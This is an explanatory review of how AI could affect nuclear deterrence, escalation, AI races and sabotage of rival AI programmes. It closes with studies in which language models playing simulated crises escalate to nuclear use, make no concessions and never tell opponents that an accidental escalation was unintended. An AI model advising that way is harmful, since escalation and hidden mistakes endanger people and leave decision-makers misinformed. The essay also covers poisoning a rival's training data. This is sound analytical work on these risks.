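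An AI lead might give one country a major military advantage without allowing it to disarm a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning a race to human-level AI would bring complete domination over the losers. Pimpale's timetable puts the danger of a strike near the end of the ten years that matter here. He expects political effects much sooner, because governments that feared losing their deterrent would react before anyone finished building the satellites.

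### Decoys and deception

The defender can also use AI. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study, later developed this point in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the same title, reports Geist's argument that no amount of sensing and computing will give a commander total awareness, because reasoning under uncertainty has basic limits. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines" that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* weighs this against the fear of a disarming strike and suggests that nuclear deterrence could hold if AI makes deception more effective.

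Decoys show how much deception might help a defender. Suppose an attacker has 200 warheads and each one always destroys its target. It could destroy all 100 launchers that it had located. If the defender adds 300 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from real launchers, the attacker can hit only half of the 400 targets, and on average 50 real launchers survive. The attacker might train AI to spot the decoys, but the defender can photograph its own decoys and improve them until its software can no longer pick them out. The attacker would also have few chances before a war to check whether its identifications were right.

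This does not guarantee that the hider will win. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) observes that mobile missiles and the methods for finding them develop in response to each other. Pimpale concedes that a defender can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, but thinks a country with better AI would find ways around them faster. Lieber and Press also accept that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy with enough time and motivation. The disagreement is largely about whether a defender would have that time. Countries with small arsenals and little money would have the most trouble protecting their forces.

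Deception can also undermine stability. False signals may make it harder for a government to attack, but also harder for it to tell whether it is under attack. Geist argues that AI could have a huge effect on strategic stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

### Chinese assessments of American AI

On 23 November 2026 the *New York Times* published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers warn in these studies that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears the United States could attack any weapon as soon as it left its hiding place or began to move, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* on the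 Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

The most widely reported claim comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that AI and other technologies could shorten the American decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* makes clear that this scenario is about American decisions, so the 90 seconds is not the time China's leaders would have to respond.

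Faster American decisions could matter to China because they would leave its mobile launchers less time to move. Suppose a satellite loses sight of a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and the attacking missile takes ten minutes to arrive. With a 15-minute decision, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 870 square kilometres when the missile arrives. With a 90-second decision, the area shrinks to about 185 square kilometres. If the missile takes 30 minutes, the areas are about 2,800 and 1,400 square kilometres, so the faster decision matters less. The launcher's movement would not be a problem for an attacker that could keep it in view and redirect the missile in flight.

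The review is good evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review neither shows that AI can already locate China's missiles nor contains an official statement from Beijing. Military researchers may also have professional reasons to emphasise a rival's strengths. But Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the *Times* that these risks carry considerable weight in China's strategic thinking.

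The fear also predates today's AI. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, cites Chinese articles from 2018 and 2019 on the threat that precise conventional weapons pose to nuclear forces. Xi Jinping began expanding China's arsenal about ten years ago. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, emphasises political causes, especially Chinese leaders' wish for the United States to accept their system as legitimate. AI may give China another reason to build more weapons, but it can't explain most of the buildup so far.

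### How a threatened state might respond

The quickest response is to adopt launch on warning. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan writes that the academy's researchers think China must choose between this policy and losing its whole arsenal, though other press accounts of the review do not include that claim. Marshall Billingslea, a former American arms control envoy, shares the Pentagon's view that China is already moving toward launch on warning, and told a Senate committee in December 2025 that this created "a hair trigger kind of environment", according to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025).

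Whether launch on warning makes a state safer depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government puts the yearly chance of a disarming strike at 1 in 1,000. Launch on warning would deter nine-tenths of these attacks but add a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of firing at a false alarm. The policy removes 0.09 percentage points of risk and adds 0.05, so it seems worthwhile. If the true chance of an attack is only 1 in 10,000, the policy removes 0.009 points and still adds 0.05. A government that overestimates the chance of an attack because it overestimates a rival's AI could therefore increase the danger of nuclear war by adopting the policy.

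A state can also disperse its forces by sending launchers into the countryside and submarines to sea. This makes them harder to destroy, but the preparations can look like the start of an attack. A rival considering a first strike would also have a reason to act before the launchers left their garrisons. For China, dispersal might mean taking warheads out of storage and fitting them to missiles, which would look especially threatening.

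If leaders fear that an attack would kill them or cut their communications, they may authorize officers in advance to fire. This protects the ability to retaliate, but it also means more people could start a nuclear war, perhaps after mistaking a failed radio link for a sign of attack. Leaders with the same fear could also turn to automation like Perimeter. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, tentatively finds that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability appear less likely to adopt AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A state that feared another country's AI could undermine its second-strike capability might therefore take more risks with its own AI.

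Larger arsenals take longer to build but are less dangerous in a crisis. If a state increases its launchers from 100 to 400 and p stays at 0.99, the average number that survive rises from one to four, and the attacker's chance of destroying them all falls from 37 to about 2 per cent. China has built about 320 new silos in its northern deserts and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China's stockpile to reach around 1,500 warheads by 2035. A rival may respond with more warheads or better defences, so the added security may not last. Arsenals also grow for reasons that have little to do with AI. France, for example, announced an increase in March 2026 to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

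A lagging state might also try to stop its rival from gaining an AI lead, through sabotage or, at the extreme, a preventive attack on data centres, which would probably start a war. Pimpale considers treaties that would limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but sees little reason for the leading country to accept them. He does not consider that the leader has a reason to accept limits because a frightened rival with its missiles on launch on warning endangers the leader too.

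Talks have so far dealt more with human control than with the sensors and weapons that threaten a country's ability to retaliate. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day, according to Clubic, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. That promise would do little to reassure a Chinese commander who feared that American satellites could find his launchers, since a human could still order a strike on them.

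## How conventional war and the AI race could turn nuclear

A war between two nuclear powers would probably begin with conventional weapons, and the fighting could endanger nuclear forces even if neither side meant to attack them. Ford thinks the nuclear risk from military AI may be much greater where conventional fighting interacts with deterrence than inside nuclear command. AI might also help start the war, because a government that expects AI to give a rival lasting dominance could decide to sabotage or attack the rival's programme while it still can.

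### Targets with two roles

According to Ford, leaders fighting another nuclear power have to play two overlapping games. They try to win the conventional war while keeping it from turning nuclear. Some targets matter in both games, such as a command post that directs both conventional and nuclear forces, or a missile unit that can fire either kind of warhead.

In an imagined war over Taiwan, American software ranks Chinese targets by how much their loss would weaken China's conventional campaign. A theatre command post ranks near the top because it directs forces across the region. But *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites research for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute indicating that theatre command posts also process early-warning data, so the same post may help to warn China of a nuclear attack. An American officer approves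 the strike for purely conventional reasons, and China loses part of its ability to detect incoming missiles.

The software next picks a missile base that has been firing on American airfields. China's Rocket Force has both conventional and nuclear missions, so the attack may also destroy nuclear launchers. To China's leaders, who now have fewer weapons and are less able to detect incoming attacks, the two strikes look like the start of a disarming attack. If they expect to lose their remaining nuclear forces, they may disperse them or even fire them. Strategists call this pressure "use or lose".

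China's command system might reduce that pressure. According to the same research, a nuclear launch order would most likely go from the Central Military Commission directly to the launch units, bypassing the theatre commands. The first strike would therefore damage China's warning more than its ability to retaliate. A strike on a command post is also weaker evidence of a disarming attack if conventional campaigns routinely hit such posts. The loss of nuclear launchers would be harder to ignore because it would reduce what China could fire back, whatever the attacker intended.

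Ford notes that all three of the largest nuclear powers have contemplated using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. The 2018 US nuclear review allowed for nuclear use after a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack". Russia's 2024 guidance allows for it if conventional aggression critically threatens the country's sovereignty or territory. For China, Ford relies on 2004 guidance to its missile forces, which discussed "nuclear coercion" against a strong enemy that was winning a conventional war. That evidence is old, and China repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first in two white papers in 2025, though Ford does not find the promise credible.

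States have already hit targets of this kind. India struck Pakistani bases with probable nuclear roles in May 2025, and Ukraine has attacked Russian strategic bombers. Neither case led to nuclear use. The first part of the sequence has therefore happened, but the last step, from a damaged nuclear force to a nuclear launch, is inferred from how frightened leaders would behave. The restraint in these two cases is reassuring, but a larger war could end differently, since the victim might lose many more weapons in a few days.

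### Faster target lists

Ford accepts that this danger exists in any intense war between nuclear powers. He thinks AI could add to it by making it harder for leaders to follow their own battle plans and to stop a strike that would alarm the enemy's nuclear commanders. He cites a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, who told *Time* that a decade ago about 20 intelligence officers needed some 250 days to gather 200 to 250 targets, and that AI now does that work in a week.

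Suppose five targets on a list of 250 have a nuclear role. At the old pace of about one target a day, a reviewer would see one of the five about every seven weeks and could ask a specialist about it. At the new pace, all five come up in the same week. If the reviewers miss them, the enemy may suffer five strikes on nuclear-related sites within days, which looks far more like a deliberate campaign than five strikes over eight months.

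Producing a target list faster does not always lead to faster strikes, because missile flight times and munitions stocks still limit the attacker. Software could also prevent some of these mistakes. A commander could give the program a list of nuclear-related sites and require a senior officer to approve any strike on them, and the program would apply that rule more consistently than a tired analyst. But the rule protects only sites the attacker knows have a nuclear role, and governments try to keep those roles secret.

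Ford doubts that anyone could train AI to play both games well. Developers can score a targeting program on the damage its recommendations cause. They have no comparable data on what leads a government to use nuclear weapons in a conventional war between nuclear powers, because none has ever done so. The effect of a strike may also depend on its timing. Destroying a radar might look like routine preparation on the first day of a war, but like the start of an attack after a nuclear threat.

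Some attacks on nuclear command would be intentional. Ford recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a unit in 1982–83 to study, among other things, how to jam Soviet military networks or insert false signals into them. He assumes that such options still exist and that AI could make them more effective. The defender would probably use AI to look for intrusions, and would then depend on its accuracy. A false alarm could persuade leaders that an enemy was about to cut them off from their weapons, while a missed intrusion could leave them unable to respond to a real attack.

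Uncrewed weapons may affect whether governments decide to fight. Ford quotes an argument from *Time* that sending an uncrewed submersible instead of a warship through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would feel less confrontational, and so would sinking it. Governments might therefore take more risks and drift into a larger conflict. But losing a drone also creates less pressure to retaliate. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a strike because he thought the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

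### Weaker rules for conventional weapons

Saalman finds that the United States calls for "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. This distinction is difficult to maintain for equipment that serves both purposes, such as the B-52 bomber. Saalman lists sensor pods with AI among the additions to the B-52, and the same software could fall under different standards from one mission to the next.

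China's position has become less specific. In 2024 it agreed with the United States on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its 2025 white paper on arms control returned to an older phrase about "relevant weapon systems". The weapons Saalman associates with autonomy include China's CJ-10 cruise missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. India supports human judgement and oversight of autonomous weapons but says little about nuclear uses. Neither China nor India has endorsed the declarations on responsible military AI from international summits in 2023 and 2024. Sixty-three countries supported the 2024 declaration.

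Saalman's study compares the three governments' statements with reports about their equipment from technical journals, news media and industry. It is a good guide to where AI may be entering nuclear and related systems, but it cannot establish how much authority the software has, and many of the American entries are cases where AI "may have been" added. The study does not cover Russia, the other country with a very large arsenal.

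American policy is pushing AI fastest into non-nuclear military uses, which are less restricted. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 spreads AI tools across the department, which has prioritised planning, intelligence and operations over nuclear uses. This supports Ford's view of where the risk lies, but it doesn't show that the tools have made a nuclear crisis more likely. Good intelligence could also help a commander recognise a nuclear site and avoid attacking it.

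### Small wars that draw in large powers

A conventional war between nuclear powers might grow out of a smaller one. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, criticise researchers for concentrating on direct confrontations between great powers. They point to the South China Sea, where a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels could bring in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines. In Sudan's civil war, at least six outside states have given material support to the fighters.

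They break the danger into four factors:

risk = number of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × share that nobody manages to calm down.

They call the result a conditional probability, but it includes the number of wars, so it is a rate of great-power wars over time. An example with invented numbers shows which factor matters most. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars a year, 10 per cent draw in opposing great powers, 5 per cent of those produce a serious confrontation, and leaders defuse 98 per cent of the confrontations. The result is 60 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.006 great-power wars a year, or one every 167 years. If AI-made disinformation and faster decisions cut the success rate from 98 to 96 per cent, the rate of great-power wars doubles.

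The main objection is that the Cold War had dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that leaders kept the danger under control because they had established communication channels and hours to decide, and that AI could weaken both protections. The Cold War record is too short to settle the matter. At the rates in the example, the chance of 45 years without a great-power war is about 76 per cent before the change and 58 per cent after it.

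There is other evidence that the Cold War was dangerous. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. A study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defend an ally found that the commitment failed to prevent escalation in 41 per cent of them. These figures show that deterrence and warning often went wrong, but not that proxy wars in particular nearly caused a nuclear war.

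Proxies can also keep rivals from confronting each other directly. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much sharper after it invaded openly in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues accept this and allow that AI could improve crisis management. They judge it "somewhat likely" that AI-enabled proxy conflict will raise the chance of a great-power war, but they are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size, which may be small.

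### Attacking before a rival's AI is ready

A race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work, could lead to preventive war. If the first country to build AGI could dominate all others, its rivals would have a reason to attack before it succeeded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among five ways a race to AGI could end in catastrophe. They think it especially plausible if the leading country cannot convince others that it would not use AGI against them.

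Nuclear weapons normally make it a bad idea to strike first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a break-even point. Let V be the gain from a successful nuclear first strike, π the chance of success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of acting. The attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is small enough to ignore, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success breaks even when V is one-ninth of D. At a 10 per cent chance, the gain would have to be nine times the damage. The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, where it assumes the winner dominates completely, so the loser cannot retaliate and gains no safety by waiting. That assumption matters because a country that loses the race still has its nuclear weapons unless the winner can destroy them or block their delivery.

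The calculation is different for an attack on data centres, because even a successful one leaves the rival's nuclear forces intact. If r is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, attacking is worthwhile only when πV is greater than rD, again ignoring smaller losses. If π were 50 per cent and r were 5 per cent, both invented values, V would have to be more than a tenth of D.

V now stands for the harm that the attacker expects to avoid, which depends more on beliefs than on facts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can bring lasting dominance, that the United States is on course to get it, and that it would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Suppose Beijing put the chances of these at 50, 40 and 50 per cent, each assuming that those before it were true. The chance of all three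 would then be 10 per cent. If Beijing thought the outcome as bad as a nuclear war, V would be a tenth of D and an attack would break even by its estimate, even if all three beliefs were wrong.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that a government would go this far. Officials may dismiss superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another over what looks like harmless computing. But leaders could think differently if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They also worry that an AI race could worsen the existing dispute over Taiwan, which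 makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Attacking a rival to stop it from developing a technology has at best partial precedent. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. A major attack on a nuclear-armed rival just to stop a technology would be new, and specialists disagree widely about the odds of one. Patell and Guest place the mutual sabotage proposal, discussed next, at the high end of the range and work from the RAND Corporation at the low end.

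### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect rivals to disable its project, so none would try. They believe MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

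Sabotage would begin with spying on AI developers, followed by covert interference, such as corrupting a model's training data or making chips fail more often. A country could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and after that to missile strikes on them. The last stage is a wider conflict that threatens targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, and they want countries to improve their cyberattacks to avoid the need for such strikes. They also recommend putting data centres far from cities, allowing inspections, and agreeing in advance on what each step means. Countries should not try to make their data centres invulnerable, because a rival might think they were about to race ahead.

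*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Both abilities are uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even countries at war have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks on each other. AI might also help developers repair weaknesses in their own software. If cyberattacks stopped working, a country could enforce the arrangement only by threatening missile strikes. It might then risk nuclear war by attacking a data centre where it wrongly believed a dangerous model was being trained.

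Covert sabotage can also be misread. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, which gives saboteurs cover. But developers will not take sabotage as a warning to stop if it looks like an ordinary fault, and those who fear sabotage may mistake real faults for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the arrangement would last even if these problems could be solved, because better algorithms and chips should eventually let developers build powerful models without huge data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets.

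There is evidence for the first stages. The Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iranian enrichment equipment, and Ford cites reports that Russia has planted false information in material used to train Western chatbots. He and Craig Wiener have proposed that the United States disrupt adversaries' work on superintelligence, so at least one former senior official treats the idea as practical policy. None of this shows that the threat of sabotage would deter a government from building advanced AI, or that the exchange would stop before anyone fired missiles.

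*AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that the data centres that train and run military AI are becoming plausible wartime targets, as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. If one of them also processed intelligence for nuclear commanders, an attack meant to slow a rival's AI could disable its early warning too.

### Racing and reassurance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think countries would do better to avoid the AI race. They start with the usual argument for racing and change its assumptions one at a time. The numbers in the table only rank the results for the country making the choice, with higher numbers being better.

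| Own choice | Rival's choice | Usual argument for racing | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the usual argument, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, including nuclear instability. They then lower the value of winning, partly because a rival could steal the leading model and catch up. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But in the last column, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race.

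They answer that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too, so it cannot treat the rival's choice as fixed. They also leave open the possibility that the dangers of a race, which include human extinction, are worse than losing to a rival. If so, the 1 in the last column would fall below 0, and holding back would be at least as good in every case. The table can't be used to decide between these views, because they differ on how bad each outcome would be.

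It is also unclear whether China is in such a race. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and find that China does not behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has been inconsistent too, allowing Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. A secret programme might not show up in this evidence, however, and two of the three researchers also wrote the paper that makes the case against racing.

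Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the earlier example, lowering Beijing's estimate of hostile American intentions from 50 to 25 per cent would halve V, and the expected losses from an attack would then exceed the gains. Public promises could help, as could rules written into AI systems about respecting other countries' sovereignty. But a government that intended to dominate others would also have reason to make these promises, then break them once it had the power. Even a sincere government might change its mind or lose office to one with other plans. Reassurance also has to cover companies, because Chinese military researchers have treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power.

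## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't observe a language model advising a president in a real nuclear crisis, so they put models into simulated ones and record their choices. The results differ widely. In 20 of 21 games from February 2026, at least one side reached what the researcher classed as nuclear use. In a multiple-choice test from August, each of eight models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was tested in both.

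### Two studies from 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) had older models run invented countries in a war game. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and a few arms races ended in nuclear use.

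*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the humans. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes the study's own milder wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario. The comparison is valuable because the newer studies don't include experts. But the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would have held back from nuclear use where models did not.

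### Twenty-one games between three models

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. One country had about 1,900 warheads and a weaker army, while the other had about 350 warheads and far more troops.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Each action had a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only its description. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won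 the game. To simulate accidents, the program replaced 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear-level moves with more extreme ones.

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The table shows the share of those appearances in which the model reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (score 125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
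| Limited nuclear use or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which its intelligence agencies reported that an enemy attack was imminent. GPT-5.2 never chose it, although Payne writes in some footnotes that it did. In the other two cases, the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's move to that level. One of those moves had been a final warning, but the other was already a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes.

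GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. In the nine games with no deadline except a 40-turn limit, it lost all four of its matches against other models and reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of six appearances. In the twelve games that ended at a fixed turn, it won six of eight matches and reached that level every time. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude did worse with deadlines, winning two of six matches compared with all six without them.

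Payne concludes that a model can seem restrained until time runs out. But the games with deadlines also had more desperate stories. In one prompt, success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another, "all options must be considered" because the regime faced destruction. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the imminent-attack scenario when the game did not enforce the deadline, which supports his explanation, but those rounds are not among the 21 games. A cleaner test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

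The models made no concessions in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 actions available to them were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

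A simpler explanation is that the rules gave a player that cared only about winning little reason to concede. The more forceful side gained territory, so conceding usually meant losing territory, and some scenarios warned that allies would defect if the leader backed down. An all-out nuclear attack could even win the game, because the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn.

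When an accident made a model's move more extreme, the program told the model privately and prompted it to consider telling the other side. Accidents happened on 46 turns, and no model ever told its opponent that the escalation was unintended. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. The scoring is harder to blame for the models' silence, because territory depended on actions, not messages. In a real crisis, an adviser that never suggested explaining a mistake could make inadvertent escalation much harder to stop.

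### What the 95 per cent counts

Many accounts of these games repeat that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. Payne does report "tactical nuclear use" in 95 per cent of games (20 out of 21), counting any game in which at least one side made a move scoring 450 or more. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, which is a much weaker claim and easy to confuse with the first.

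The category of 450 or more includes two threats that don't involve firing a weapon, one to destroy cities and the other described as a final warning. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. If none of those led to a strike later in the game, about 17 games with nuclear strikes would remain, or 81 per cent. The count also appears to include moves that became nuclear only by accident. The rate for individual players is lower, at 32 of 42 appearances, or 76 per cent, because either side can put a game in the category. The headline figure is therefore somewhat too high as a measure of nuclear use, which was still common in these games.

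### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, a team from CSIS and Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build a bomb. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and picked one of five options, which were to avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

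The team varied the country and added sentences to the scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of 380,560 responses. The table shows the results for escalation.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts on which all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
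| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose both nuclear use and non-escalation more often than any other model. Its answers were also the most consistent, so a model that answers consistently is not necessarily cautious.

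Across all the models, the five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Officials could easily miss this inconsistency. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. But if five officials each ask once, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will.

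The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues caution that their design cannot show whether the differences reflect an accurate understanding of doctrine or bias.

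The added sentences had smaller effects. One version of the prompts described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This version increased the rate of nuclear options by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models.

Models that were cautious on one nuclear question were not always cautious on others. Every model advised against building a bomb at least 99 per cent of the time, but the models rejected arms control agreements in 41 to 72 per cent of their answers.

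### Answers outside the menu

The escalation questions offered four ways to escalate and only one way not to, so a model might choose a nuclear threat because it had no better option. To check this, Jensen and colleagues repeated one prompt from each of 17 scenarios with "None of the above" as an extra option. They asked any model that chose it to propose an alternative. The models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects.

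For escalation, most of the alternatives combined several measures, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 had a nuclear element. Two of the researchers separately matched each alternative to the closest original option. For 28 alternatives, at least one researcher chose the answer that the model had usually given before, and for only 20 of these did both. Of the other 12, eight leaned towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force.

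Jensen and colleagues take this as support for their original options. That is fair for the broad pattern, but the check covered only eight escalation scenarios. The arms control results look less reliable because models rejected both options in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions instead. Many of the refusals in the main test may have been objections to the terms on offer.

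### Why GPT-5.2 looks both cautious and reckless

In Touchent's experiment, GPT-5.2 advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a board game against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent told the model that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but told it nothing about civilians. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the language and on which side was ahead. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The high launch rate is therefore evidence that GPT-5.2 will make a winning move in a game, but weak evidence of how it would act in a crisis where the enemy can fire back.

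Part of the gap between the other two studies comes from counting. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 16 turns and so 31 decisions between the two players. If every decision carried Gemini's 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45%.

Behaviour that is rare in single answers can therefore be common over a whole game, but repeated decisions cannot explain GPT-5.2's results. It made about 20 decisions per appearance, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the level of nuclear use at each decision would lead it there in only about 0.2 per cent of appearances. It reached that level in 64 per cent.

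The rest of the gap must come from differences in the tests. In a long game, a model may be losing, and its opponent may already have used nuclear weapons, whereas each benchmark question stands alone. The game also offered several sizes of nuclear strike, including a limited one on a military target, while the benchmark had a single option for nuclear use. The use of real countries may matter too. In the "None of the above" check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and an invented country has no such history. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

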